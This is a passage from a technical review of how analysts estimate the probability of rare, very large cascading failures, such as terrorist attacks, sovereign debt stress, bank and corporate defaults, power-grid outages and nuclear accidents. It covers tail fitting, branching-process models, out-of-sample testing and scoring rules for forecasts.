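| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard's range of 11 to 35% covers only the central estimates. Statistical tests could not separate the power law from the stretched exponential or the lognormal, which both eventually fall faster than any power law, yet the three curves' estimates differ by a factor of three. Letting the cut-off vary widened the interval most. In 15% of the samples, the fitted cut-off was 4 or 5 deaths and the tail was heavier.

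*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist event"* (2014), a comment on the paper, refitted the same data with the generalized Pareto distribution at several cut-offs. Excluding 9/11, the data include 853 attacks that killed more than 10 people, 102 that killed more than 50 and 33 that killed more than 100. At the highest cut-off, the tail looked light and the estimated probability of an attack on the scale of 9/11 dropped to nearly zero. The comment reasonably questions whether 853 mostly modest attacks are comparable to 9/11, but 33 events are too few to establish a light tail. If the estimated shape is near zero, its standard error is about 0.17, so the data remain compatible with a power law whose tail index is about 3.

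Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested how often Clauset and Woodard's 90% intervals contained the true probability. They ran Clauset and Woodard's code on three kinds of artificial data for which that probability was known, with the cut-off either given or estimated. The intervals contained the true probability roughly 90% of the time in four of the six combinations, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. One of these two failures came from data that followed a generalized Pareto distribution, for which the code tended to choose too low a cut-off and too heavy a tail.

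Clauset and Woodard, in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), accept that modern statistics has no clear rule for comparing models fitted above different cut-offs. Raising the cut-off leaves fewer events, so the answer may change because of the shape of the tail or just because the sample is smaller. They prefer the power law partly because it has fewer parameters to overfit, and partly because it was the only tail model with published explanations of why large attacks would follow it. The second reason uses evidence other than the event sizes, as Pisarenko and Sornette also recommended for earthquakes.

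Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 between 2012 and 2021. Their three models gave 4 to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46% with 2,000, and 64 to 94% with 10,000. The assumed attack rate affects the results more than the choice of tail model does, and the forecasts assume that the distribution of attack sizes stays the same.

### Sovereign stress in Latin America

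Financial crises offer far fewer events. Vallarino (2026), in *Sovereign Stress Avalanches and Network Amplification in Latin America*, studied monthly data from October 2007 to April 2026 on the extra interest that eleven governments pay to borrow in dollars. A country counts as stressed in a month when this spread rises by more than 1.5 times its usual monthly variation. The size of an "avalanche" is the number of countries stressed in the same month. Forty months had at least one stressed country.

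Vallarino reports an exponent α of 1.77, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.77 as defined here, because his formula for the probability of an avalanche of at least size s is s^(−(α − 1)). A tail index of 0.77 implies an infinite mean, whereas 1.77 would imply a finite one. Under the fitted law, an avalanche that is ten times rarer than another is 20 times larger. Using 1.77 as the tail index would make it only 3.7 times larger.

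The Hill formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 for 40 events, or a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.0. That interval understates the uncertainty. The automatic method set the cut-off at one country, the smallest possible avalanche, so the fit covers every event, not just the tail. An avalanche cannot hit more than eleven countries, but the fitted law puts at least a tenth of all avalanches above that size. Two of the three avalanches that hit all eleven countries were in September and October 2008, so they are hardly independent.

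The data do not single out a power law either. A test against the lognormal favored the lognormal, but inconclusively (p = 0.107). For avalanche sizes, the test could not separate the power law from an exponential. Vallarino acknowledges this, noting that 40 events are fewer than the 50 usually recommended for a stable estimate. When he repeated the fit with stricter definitions of stress, the tail index stayed between 0.70 and 0.83 up to a threshold of twice the usual variation. At 2.25 times, only 13 avalanches remained and the index jumped to 1.5, then fell back to 0.7 at 2.5 times.

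The existence of large joint episodes is much better established than their exact distribution. When Vallarino randomly shuffled each country's stressed months in 1,000 trials, the largest avalanche averaged 3.5 countries and never reached eleven. His further tests point mostly to common shocks rather than stress passing between countries.

### Capping losses at the size of the system

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, build the limit on a real system's losses into the fit. If L is the smallest loss of interest and H the largest possible one, they convert every loss Y into a new quantity Z:

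Z = L − H·ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Small losses hardly change, while losses close to the limit stretch towards infinity. With L = 1 and H = 100, a loss of 10 becomes 10.5, a loss of 50 becomes 69 and a loss of 99 becomes 460. Z has no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to it in the usual way. Converting the fitted tail back gives a finite mean for the original losses, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean. If the fit starts at L, it is

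L + (H − L)·e^c·c^α·Γ(1 − α, c), with c = ασ/H

where Γ is the incomplete gamma function. They prefer this smooth conversion to cutting the distribution off at H, which leaves an abrupt cliff and gives a higher mean when α is below 1.

In the ten-loss example, L and ασ are both 10 billion. The table gives the average loss above the cut-off with α at its central estimate, at each end of its interval, and at 1.

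| α | No limit | Limit of 1,000 billion | Limit of 10,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 | 17 billion | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| 1.5 | 30 billion | 27 billion | 29 billion |
| 1 | infinite | 50 billion | 73 billion |
| 0.57 | infinite | 136 billion | 389 billion |

The limit makes every mean finite but adds no information about α. With a limit of 1,000 billion, the mean could still be anywhere between 17 and 136 billion. When α is below 1, the mean depends heavily on the limit, so the analyst needs to know the limit accurately.

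A war cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, set H to the world population of 7.2 billion when they applied the method to 565 conflicts since the year 1. Without this limit, the fitted tail would have had no mean. With it, they estimated that the true average is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded conflicts, since a sample that contains few of the largest possible wars understates the mean. Their tail estimates were robust to varying the death tolls between historians' low and high figures, and their conclusions were robust to leaving out a third of the data. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the same approach for pandemics.

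The size of a banking crisis has a less obvious limit. Laeven and Valencia's output loss adds up four years of shortfall, so it can't exceed a little over 400% of a year's GDP, the loss if the economy produced nothing for all four years. This limit is certain to hold, but it's too high to rule out much. The tail of earthquake sizes starts to fall more steeply far below any limit set by the size of the Earth, and the tail of crisis losses might also steepen well below its limit.

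### Priors on the tail index

Bayesian statistics offers another reply to small samples. The analyst states in advance which values of α are plausible, as a probability distribution called a prior, and then updates it with the data. For the power law, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/b. Multiplying it by the likelihood α^k·e^(−αS) gives another gamma distribution, with mean

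(a + k) / (b + S)

The prior therefore acts like *a* extra events whose logarithms add up to *b*. Suppose two analysts each hold a prior worth 20 events. One expects α to be about 1 (*a* = 20, *b* = 20), perhaps because large wars have tails that heavy. The other expects about 3 (*a* = 20, *b* = 6.67), a typical value for daily share returns. Both then see data with a Hill estimate of 1.5.

| Tail events in the data | α for the analyst who expected 1 | α for the analyst who expected 3 | Size of an event ten times rarer |
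|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 7.7 or 2.8 times larger |
| 40 | 1.29 | 1.80 | 6.0 or 3.6 times larger |
| 380 | 1.46 | 1.54 | 4.8 or 4.5 times larger |

With ten events, the prior has twice the weight of the data, and the two analysts' estimates differ about as much as if each had averaged their own opinion with the data. By 380 events, they almost agree. With a weaker prior, worth 5 events, their estimates after ten events would still be 1.3 and 1.8.

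A prior on the tail index α is useful when it adds real evidence, such as estimates from comparable systems or a mechanism that implies a particular value. The analyst can then say where the number came from, and others can replace it. But a narrow posterior interval can look like a finding about crises when most of its precision came from the prior. For example, a prior that rules out α below 1 guarantees a finite mean event size whatever the data. An analyst who combines a prior with only a few events should therefore report results under at least two priors. If the results differ widely, worst-case versions of extreme-value estimates may be more useful than another best guess.

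### Uncertainty about α thickens the tail

All the extrapolations so far used a single value of α. An analyst who is unsure of α should instead average the probability of a large loss over all its plausible values. For the ten losses, with no prior evidence at all (a and b both zero), the averaged probability that a loss above the cut-off exceeds x is

(1 + ln(x/u)/6.67)^(−10)

| Size of loss relative to the cut-off | Probability with α = 1.5 | Probability averaged over α | Ratio |
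|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2% | 5.1% | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 0.10% | 0.52% | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 0.003% | 0.08% | 26 |

The gap widens with size because low values of α, though unlikely, account for most of the very largest losses. At large enough sizes, the averaged curve falls more slowly than any power law, so its mean is infinite even though the best estimate of α implies a finite one. More data narrow the gap, and with 380 events a loss 1,000 times the cut-off is only about 15% more likely than under the single-value estimate. But the mean remains infinite for any finite number of events.

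The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument famous in a 2009 paper on climate catastrophe. In his simplest case, outcomes follow a bell curve whose spread is unknown. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. Weitzman then valued outcomes with a standard utility function, under which harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss was infinite for any finite amount of data. This "dismal theorem" implies that a society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid the risk. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He argued that the answer depends on how bad the worst case can be, which is hard to learn from ordinary data.

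William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only if people are strongly averse to risk, there is no limit to how bad ruin can be, the tail is very fat, and society cannot learn and act in time. If any of these conditions fails, the expected loss may be finite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis then works. Banking crises often don't meet the last condition because they develop over weeks or months and central banks step in.

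His objection addresses the infinity, but averaging over α still makes very large losses more probable, whatever the utility function. A limit on losses also makes the mean finite but does not remove this effect. Suppose the ten-loss system can lose at most 1,000 billion dollars, and any larger loss is counted as that amount. The average loss above the cut-off is then 28 billion if α is known to be 1.5, and 37 billion after averaging over α. With a limit of 10,000 billion, the two figures are 29 and 52 billion.

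## Fitting the transmission mechanism from small failures and exposure data

Large cascades are too rare to estimate the tail from them alone, but small failures are common, and analysts can observe many of the links along which failure spreads, such as loans between banks. From these they can try to estimate how one failure leads to the next, and then compute how often long chains occur. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014), on power grids, argues that estimating the parameters of a branching process takes much less data than estimating the distribution of total failures directly, and that analysts can then predict the distribution from the parameters. This approach assumes that large cascades consist of the same steps as small ones, only more of them.

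### Counting the failures that each failure causes

The simplest estimate of R divides the number of failures that followed from an earlier one by the number of all failures. If n cascades each began with one failure and contain S failures in total, then S − n of them followed from an earlier one, so

R = (S − n) / S

When the number of further failures per failure is Poisson, this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, and its standard error is √(R(1 − R)/n).

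Suppose a record contains 56 cascades with 560 failures in total. The estimate is 504/560, or 0.90, with a standard error of 0.04, so the 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.98.

| R | Mean cascade size | Chance of 100 failures or more | Chance of 1,000 failures or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 5.6 | 0.26% | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 6.3% | 1 in 100 |

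The record is informative about cascades of the sizes it contains. It should include about one cascade of 100 or more failures, and the estimated chance of such a cascade varies by a factor of 24 across the interval for R. For cascades of 1,000 failures, the estimated chance varies by a factor of a thousand across the upper half of the interval alone. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 would take about 3,500 cascades with 35,000 failures in total, and the chance of a cascade of 1,000 failures could still be anywhere from 1 in 380,000 to 1 in 30,000.

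Some power companies have records of nearly that length. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, studied 10,942 automatic line outages that a North American utility logged over 14 years. The log gives the time of each outage but not which outage caused which, so they started a new cascade whenever more than an hour had passed since the last outage, and a new generation within a cascade whenever more than a minute had passed. This gave 6,687 cascades, of which 84% ended in the first generation. On average, there were 0.28 outages in the next generation for each outage.

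With so many outages, the sampling error on that figure is only about 0.01, so decisions about what to count matter more. If the analysts had kept only the 1,098 cascades that spread, R would have been 0.57 or higher. The time rule also counts some coincidental outages as if earlier outages had caused them. Dobson and his co-authors put these at 4 to 6% of outages, which they consider acceptable when R is 0.28. The same error has a larger effect when R is near 1. In the record of 56 cascades, reclassifying 28 of the 560 failures as the starts of new cascades lowers R from 0.90 to 0.85 and the mean size from 10 to 6.7.

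Leaving out a whole class of failures, by contrast, makes cascades look smaller than they are. Suppose each bank failure causes on average 0.5 bank failures and 0.4 fund failures, and each fund failure causes 0.4 bank failures and 0.5 fund failures. Every failure then causes 0.9 others on average, and the mean cascade has 10 members. An analyst who counts only the bank failures that banks cause directly gets an R of 0.5 and a mean cascade size of 2. A multi-type branching process avoids this error by using a table of the average number of failures of each type caused by a failure of each type. The largest eigenvalue of that table, 0.9 here, replaces R.

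### Propagation that rises as a cascade grows

Even a precise, unbiased estimate of R is of little use if R changes during a cascade. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, measured how often each generation led to another in the same 6,687 cascades. His fitted curve implies a 17% chance of continuing after the first generation, 38% after the second, 52% after the third and about 80% after the tenth.

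This greatly affects how often long cascades occur. If R stayed at 0.28, at most 1 cascade in 80,000 would reach a tenth generation, but in Dobson's fit 1 in 200 does. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) fits the number of lines lost with a power law whose tail index, as defined here, is 1.56. Extended beyond the data, that law puts the chance of a 100-line cascade at about 1 in 2,700, while a Poisson branching process with R at 0.28 puts it at practically zero.

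Dobson addressed this by fitting a power law with a single slope directly to the distribution of the number of generations. He found by resampling that 1,000 cascades, which this utility records in about two years, are enough to estimate the probability of ten or more generations to within a factor of 1.5. That is far more precise than any crisis record allows. The estimate is this precise because the record already contains about 30 cascades of that length, so the fit does not have to extrapolate. For a cascade larger than any yet seen, the analyst again has to assume that the power law holds beyond the data.

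### Corporate defaults and nuclear accidents

The best-tested example in finance is Giesecke and Kim's *Systemic Risk* (2009), which used 1,193 defaults by American companies between 1987 and 2008. Only 83 of the defaulters were financial firms, so Giesecke and Kim used the more common industrial defaults to help calibrate the rate of financial ones. They first fitted the rate of defaults in the whole economy and then the probability that the next defaulter would be a financial firm.

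Their default rate has two parts. The baseline moves with share prices and interest-rate spreads. The spillover part jumps at every default, by 2.3 defaults a year plus about half the natural logarithm of the defaulter's debt in millions of dollars, and then halves every six weeks. Dividing the jump by the decay rate, 6.06 a year, gives the number of further defaults each default brings. This is 0.75 for a firm with 100 million dollars of debt, 0.93 for one with 1 billion and 1.3 for one with 100 billion. Averaged over Giesecke and Kim's fitted distribution of debts, R is about 0.8, so each baseline default is followed by nearly four more.

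To test the fit, they rescaled time so that the model's predicted default rate was constant. If the model is right, defaults should arrive like independent random events on the rescaled timeline. The defaults matched this pattern in windows predicted to contain 4, 6, 8 or 10 defaults, but not in windows of 2, because some defaults were almost simultaneous. Removing the spillover term made the fit much worse. The statistic comparing the fits with and without the term was 213, and values above 10 count as very strong evidence.

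They also tested the model out of sample. At successive dates from the end of 1997 to the end of 2008, they refitted it to earlier data and forecast the levels that the financial default rate should exceed with 5% and 1% probability. They compared these levels with the actual rate over the following month, quarter, half-year and year. No test rejected the forecasts at the 10% significance level, although the period includes the autumn of 2008.

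This is good evidence that small and medium failures help to predict bad years, but weaker evidence about the far tail. There were 133 monthly forecasts and only 11 yearly ones. Although the yearly 1% level held in all 11 years, there would have been a 31% chance of this even if the level had a 10% chance of being too low each year. No more than a few per cent of financial firms defaulted in any year, so the tests did not include a system-wide collapse.

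Nuclear engineers have used a version of the same idea for half a century in probabilistic safety assessment, which combines the failure rates of components and operators into the probability of a major accident. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared such assessments with a list of 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009 that each killed someone or caused more than 50,000 dollars of damage. The recorded losses follow a power law with a tail index of about 0.7. In the assessments, the probability of large losses falls much faster, and events costing over a billion dollars were about a hundred times more frequent than the assessments implied.

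Sornette and his co-authors then fitted one cascade model to both curves. An accident continues to the next stage with probability β, and each stage adds Λ times as much damage as the one before. If Λ is above 1, losses follow a power law with tail index |ln β|/ln Λ.

| Fitted to | β | Λ | Tail index | Chance of exceeding 100 times a given large loss, relative to exceeding the loss itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
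| Safety assessments | 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Accident records | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1 in 12 |

The average loss is finite in one row and infinite in the other, although each parameter differs by only about 5% between them. Even a good estimate of a continuation probability could be off by that much.

A model with a few parameters can therefore describe losses that range from minor incidents to Chernobyl. The record also supports treating the start rate and transmission separately. There were 3.6 events a year between the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards, with no detectable change in the mix of large and small losses. But the fit included the largest losses, so it does not show that the small ones would have predicted them. The intervals for β and Λ allow a tail index from about 0.3 to 0.8. Sornette and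 colleagues consider the list of events too unreliable to support policy recommendations.

### Different parameters that fit the same events

The nuclear model has a third parameter, the damage done by the initiating event. Different combinations of the three can give exactly the same curve of losses. For example, a plant design with β = 0.935 and Λ = 1.1 has the same tail index, 0.7, as one with β = 0.616, Λ = 2 and 5.5 times the initial damage. No number of recorded losses could distinguish the two designs.

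If better safety barriers cut β by a tenth, the first design's tail index rises to 1.8 and its average loss becomes finite, while the second's index rises only to 0.85 and its average loss stays infinite. To choose between the designs, an analyst would need to know how damage grew within individual accidents, which a list of total losses leaves out.

Giesecke and Kim's model has the same ambiguity. When defaults cluster more than the baseline explains, one firm may have brought down another, or all of them may share an unmeasured weakness that each default helps to reveal. Giesecke and Kim designed the spillover term to cover both and did not try to separate them. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting the next few months, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to rescue a firm. Preventing one default prevents nearly four others on average if the whole R of 0.8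 is contagion, but no others if it all comes from a hidden common cause.

The resulting error can make the estimated tail too heavy or too light, because the small failures give no reason to prefer a parameter set with a heavier tail over one with a lighter tail. Analysts usually pick one set for simplicity, but it is safer to find several that fit about equally well, compute the large cascades under each, and report the range.

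### Cascades that are either small or nearly total

Watts's threshold model already produced cascades that were either small or nearly total when members had many links. *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks* (Burkholz, Herrmann and Schweitzer, 2018) derives the exact probability of every cascade size for two simple networks, one in which every member is linked to every other and a star in which all links run through a single hub. Members fail by Watts's rule, with thresholds that vary randomly around one half.

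For infinitely large networks, standard theory predicts one typical cascade size. In a fully connected network with 50 members, Burkholz and her colleagues found that cascades often had two typical sizes, one small and one close to the whole system, with few in between. The more alike the members' thresholds were, the less predictable the outcome became. Cascades still had two typical sizes in simulations with 10 million members, more than most real economic networks have.

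The star shows why small cascades can be uninformative. Suppose it has 1,000 outer members, and all thresholds, including the hub's, follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. About 48 outer members have a threshold below zero and fail immediately. About 5% of the hub's neighbours have now failed, and the hub fails too if its threshold is below that share, which has a probability of 6.6%. If the hub survives, the cascade ends at about 48 failures. If it fails, every outer member has lost its only neighbour, and about 950 of them fail in total.

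The average is about 107 failures, a number that almost never occurs. It is more than twice the size of an ordinary event and about a ninth the size of a severe one. An analyst with 20 events on record has a 26% chance of having seen only small ones. No failure spread in those events, so counting transmissions gives an R of zero and no sign that a cascade twenty times larger is possible. Extrapolating from the small peak therefore makes near-total cascades look too rare, or impossible.

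The second peak also depends on how load passes between members. Burkholz and colleagues found that it disappears in a star network if a failing member instead divides a fixed load equally among its neighbours, because a hub with many neighbours then passes very little to each. An analyst who cannot observe which rule applies cannot tell from small events whether there is a second peak.

### Behaviour that changes in a crisis

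The transmission rule may change under stress. Danielsson distinguishes two ways banks behave. On perhaps 999 days in a thousand they pursue profit, lending and borrowing as usual. On the remaining day they try to survive, so they stop lending and hoard cash, even at a large loss. That triggers runs and forced sales, which spread distress to banks that had no direct dealings with the one in trouble.

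The switch is also fast, because the first bank to withdraw has the best chance of avoiding losses. When the investment firm Archegos could not meet its lenders' demands for cash, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost immediately and mostly escaped. Nomura and Credit Suisse hesitated, and Nomura lost about 2 billion dollars and Credit Suisse about 5.5 billion. Danielsson concludes that models fitted to normal days cannot forecast how likely a crisis is or how it will unfold.

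Suppose R is 0.5 in normal times, and one cascade in a thousand starts in a crisis, when R is 1.2. An analyst who uses 0.5 for all cascades would estimate the chance of 100 or more failures as about 2 in 100 billion. But at R = 1.2 a cascade has a 31% chance of never dying out on its own, so the true chance is at least 1 in 3,200. A record of 1,000 cascades has a 37% chance of containing none from a crisis.

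Power-line outages spread further during storms. Dobson's fit puts the chance that a cascade runs to ten or more generations at 0.4% without a storm and 3.7% during one. In the 2017 study, Dobson and colleagues found an R of 0.13 for cascades without a weather-related cause and 0.55 for the 21% with one. Under a Poisson process with the pooled R of 0.28, the chance of a cascade reaching 30 outages would be about 1 in 800 million. Modeling the two groups separately raises that chance to about 1 in 16,000.

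The 0.55 estimate of transmission is probably too high. Bad weather causes many independent outages within the same hour, and the time rule counts these as consequences of one another. Long cascades were also more likely to be classed as weather-related, because a single outage with a weather code was enough. Still, the utility has storms every year, so an analyst can fit a separate model for them, which isn't possible for banking crises because they are too rare.

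Models fitted to data from calm periods usually underestimate how often large cascades occur. Rescues can offset some or all of this error, but how much depends on decisions by the authorities, which records of small failures don't contain.

### What exposure data and market prices add

Exposure data show who would lose money if a given member failed, so they rule out some transmission mechanisms that failure counts alone would allow. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and has lent 6 to each of three other banks. If it recovers nothing from a failed borrower, it can survive one of their failures but not two.

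| Share of each loan lost when a borrower fails | The bank fails after |
|---|---|
| 40% | none, even if all three fail |
| 60% | the third failure |
| 100% | the second failure |
| 40%, and the bank's other assets lose 3 in value | the third failure |

The balance sheet supplies the 10 and the 6, but not the share of a loan that lenders recover or the fall in the value of other assets. Both tend to get worse in a crisis, so a model that uses recovery rates from normal times and ignores falling prices will make banks look too safe. Espinoza, Segoviano and Yan (2020) recall in *Systemic Risk Modeling* that network models built on loans between banks predicted losses too small to be useful to policymakers during the 2008–09 crisis.

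Knowing a network's links is not always enough to predict where failure will spread. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, reconstructed the utility's network of 614 lines and located the outages on it. From one generation of outages to the next, failure moved to a neighbouring line in 17% of cases, the same line failed again in 23%, and the next failure was further away in 60%. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles. A model that lets failure pass only between neighbours, as the simplest threshold models do, would miss most of these steps.

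Market prices can reflect ways a bank might lose money that its balance sheet leaves out, because investors react to all of them. Espinoza and his co-authors combined market prices with balance-sheet data for large British banks. Their model includes loans between banks, assets that many banks hold, and feedback from lending to the wider economy. They set its parameters in four ways.

| How they set it | Parameters |
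|---|---|
| From balance sheets and public statistics | loans, deposits, capital, lending between banks, interbank interest rate |
| From share prices and estimated default probabilities | how much worse each bank does when at least one bank is in distress |
| By solving the model | each bank's aversion to risk and to default |
| By hand | the probability of a good year, the size of the economy in a bad year, how strongly loan repayments respond to it |

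Espinoza and his co-authors calibrated the model to 2005 and used it with data from June 2006 to predict each bank's shortfall in profits in a bad year. The total shortfall implied by market prices was 19% larger than the model's. They take the gap as a sign that prices reflect channels the model lacks. The evidence is uneven across banks. In their figures, the gap comes from Barclays and especially Lloyds, while the model predicted a larger shortfall than market prices implied for HSBC, the Royal Bank of Scotland and a combined entry for HBOS and Standard Chartered.

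They then closed the gap by letting each bank be more optimistic about the coming year than the calibration assumed. This gave the model one free parameter per bank to match one shortfall per bank, so it was bound to fit. They acknowledge that other channels, such as a sudden shortage of cash, could also explain the gap. Their best evidence for optimism is that the adjusted model came closer to the banks' actual borrowing in 2007, which they had not used to fit it.

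Prices also have limits. They include the extra return investors demand for bearing risk, which is why Giesecke and Kim preferred to work from actual defaults. They may also include an expectation of rescue, and they cannot reflect a danger investors have overlooked. When Espinoza and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2014 to 2016, prices implied smaller shortfalls than the model did, and closing the gap required three of the five banks to be less optimistic. The correction that made the model agree with prices before the crisis had changed direction within a decade, so a correction fitted in one period may not hold in the next.

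## Testing a calibrated model on events it has not seen

Reproducing 2008 does not test a model that was fitted to 2008, because the analyst chose its parameters to match that crisis. In the tail-fitting example, a power law fitted to all ten losses implies a return period of about 100 years for the largest, 75 billion dollars. Fitted to the other nine, it implies about 270 years. Anyone forecasting before the largest loss would have had only those nine, so the 270-year estimate is the one to judge the method by.

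An out-of-sample test holds some events back, fits the model to the rest, forecasts the missing events and scores the forecasts.

### Holding out crises by time or by country

One way to test a calibrated model is to fit it to data up to some date and forecast what came next. This matches how a regulator would use the model, but it usually leaves few crises to forecast. Another way is to fit the model to some countries and forecast the others. This leaves more crises, but they come in waves across countries, so a model fitted to half of Europe already contains information about 2008 when it is tested on the other half. Holding out a whole wave avoids this problem but reduces dozens of crises to a handful of tests.

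Splitting the data at random is a poor test of whether a model can predict new crises. Early-warning models, which estimate the chance that a crisis will begin soon, often treat about eight consecutive quarters as the run-up to each crisis. If each quarter is equally likely to go into the fitting set or the test set, there is a 99% chance that a given crisis has run-up quarters in both. A flexible model can then score well just by matching test quarters to neighbouring quarters in the fitting set.

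Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, studied 22 crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016, and estimated the probability that a crisis would begin 5 to 12 quarters ahead. From the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2016, they re-estimated each model every quarter, using only the data available at the time. A forecast made in early 2006 could generally use observations only up to early 2003, because nobody yet knew whether later quarters would precede a crisis. They also removed trends with a filter that uses only past data, and chose each method's settings using data from before mid-2005.

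The test still has two weaknesses. The first is that it depends on only nine of the 22 crises, because the other 13 came before 2007–08, and most of the nine belong to one wave. If each pair of these nine has a correlation of 0.5, together they carry about as much information as two independent crises. The second weakness is hindsight. Beutel and his co-authors picked their indicators in advance on economic grounds, to avoid selecting whatever happened to fit. But they did so a decade after 2008, using research that had already studied that crisis. Only a forecast published before the event avoids this problem.

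### How many years a test needs

A test also needs enough events to distinguish a correct model from a wrong one. Its power is the probability that it rejects a wrong model. Suppose a model puts the probability of a crisis at 1% a year when the true probability is 2%, and the analyst wants a test that has 80% power and rejects a correct model only 5% of the time. The required number of independent country-years, N, can be calculated in three steps.

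1. If the model is right, the average number of crises is 0.01N, with a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99 × N), or 0.0995√N. The analyst rejects the model if the count is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which is 0.01N + 0.164√N.
2. If the true probability is 2%, the average is 0.02N and the standard deviation is 0.14√N. The count has an 80% chance of exceeding a level 0.84 standard deviations below that average, which is 0.02N − 0.118√N.
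3. Setting the two levels equal gives 0.01N = 0.282√N, so √N is 28.2 and N is about 800.

With 800 country-years, the model predicts 8 crises, while the true rate produces 16 on average. Because crises come in whole numbers, the analyst can reject the model only if 14 or more occur, which gives the test 73% power. Bringing the power back to 80% takes about 850 country-years.

The next table applies the same formula to other pairs of probabilities. Its last column uses the earlier example in which thirty correlated countries count as five independent ones.

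| Model's yearly probability | True yearly probability | Independent country-years needed | Years of data from thirty correlated countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 240 | about 50 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 | 160 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2,800 | 560 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 1,600 |

The last row concerns the thousand-year standard behind the Basel capital rules. No crisis record could show that the true return period was 500 years instead. An evaluator of rare behaviour in AI agents has the same statistical problem, but can often run more trials.

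### Scoring rules

A scoring rule converts a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty ranks first. A rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating what they believe. The Brier score, a proper rule for yes-or-no events, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a crisis happens and 0 if it does not.

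The table compares two scoring rules for a forecaster who believes that a crisis has a 10% chance. The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the other rule uses the gap without squaring it.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected unsquared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if a crisis occurs and 0 if not. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the gap is not squared, they get the best expected score by forecasting zero whenever they believe a crisis is less likely than not, so the rule favours denying the risk of rare crises.

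Forecasts of loss size need a scoring rule that covers the whole distribution. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual loss. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score of the forecast that the loss will stay below a given level, integrated over all possible loss levels.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasters only on crisis years rewards those who exaggerate the risk. Take a country with a 2% chance of a crisis each year, and compare a forecaster who always says 2% with one who always says 90%. In crisis years alone, the average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.96 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Over all years, the averages are 0.02 and 0.79.

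*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same effect for quantities. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and a larger random part. A perfect forecaster states the knowable part, an uninformed one always states the long-run average, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all 10,000 cases | Mean squared error, cases in the top 5% |
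|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster scores ten times worse than the perfect forecaster across all events, but it scores best of the three when only extreme events are counted. This reversal is strongest where chance plays a large part, as in crises, because even an ideal forecast is then well below most extreme outcomes.

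Lerch and his co-authors cite the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 crisis as an example of this kind of judgement. People who gave no warning can be punished, as in 2012, when an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 and upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

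Grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids the dilemma. An analyst can collect all the years for which a forecaster gave a 40% chance of a crisis and check whether about 40% of them had one. Weighted scoring rules also avoid it. A weighted CRPS, for example, might add up the Brier scores only for loss levels above 10 billion dollars. Quiet years still count, so a forecaster who exaggerates the danger gets a worse score in each of them. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) extends the idea to single-number forecasts.

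### Why no score can certify a tail

Even a weighted proper scoring rule cannot determine the shape of the far tail. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that, for any true distribution, a forecast with a heavier tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

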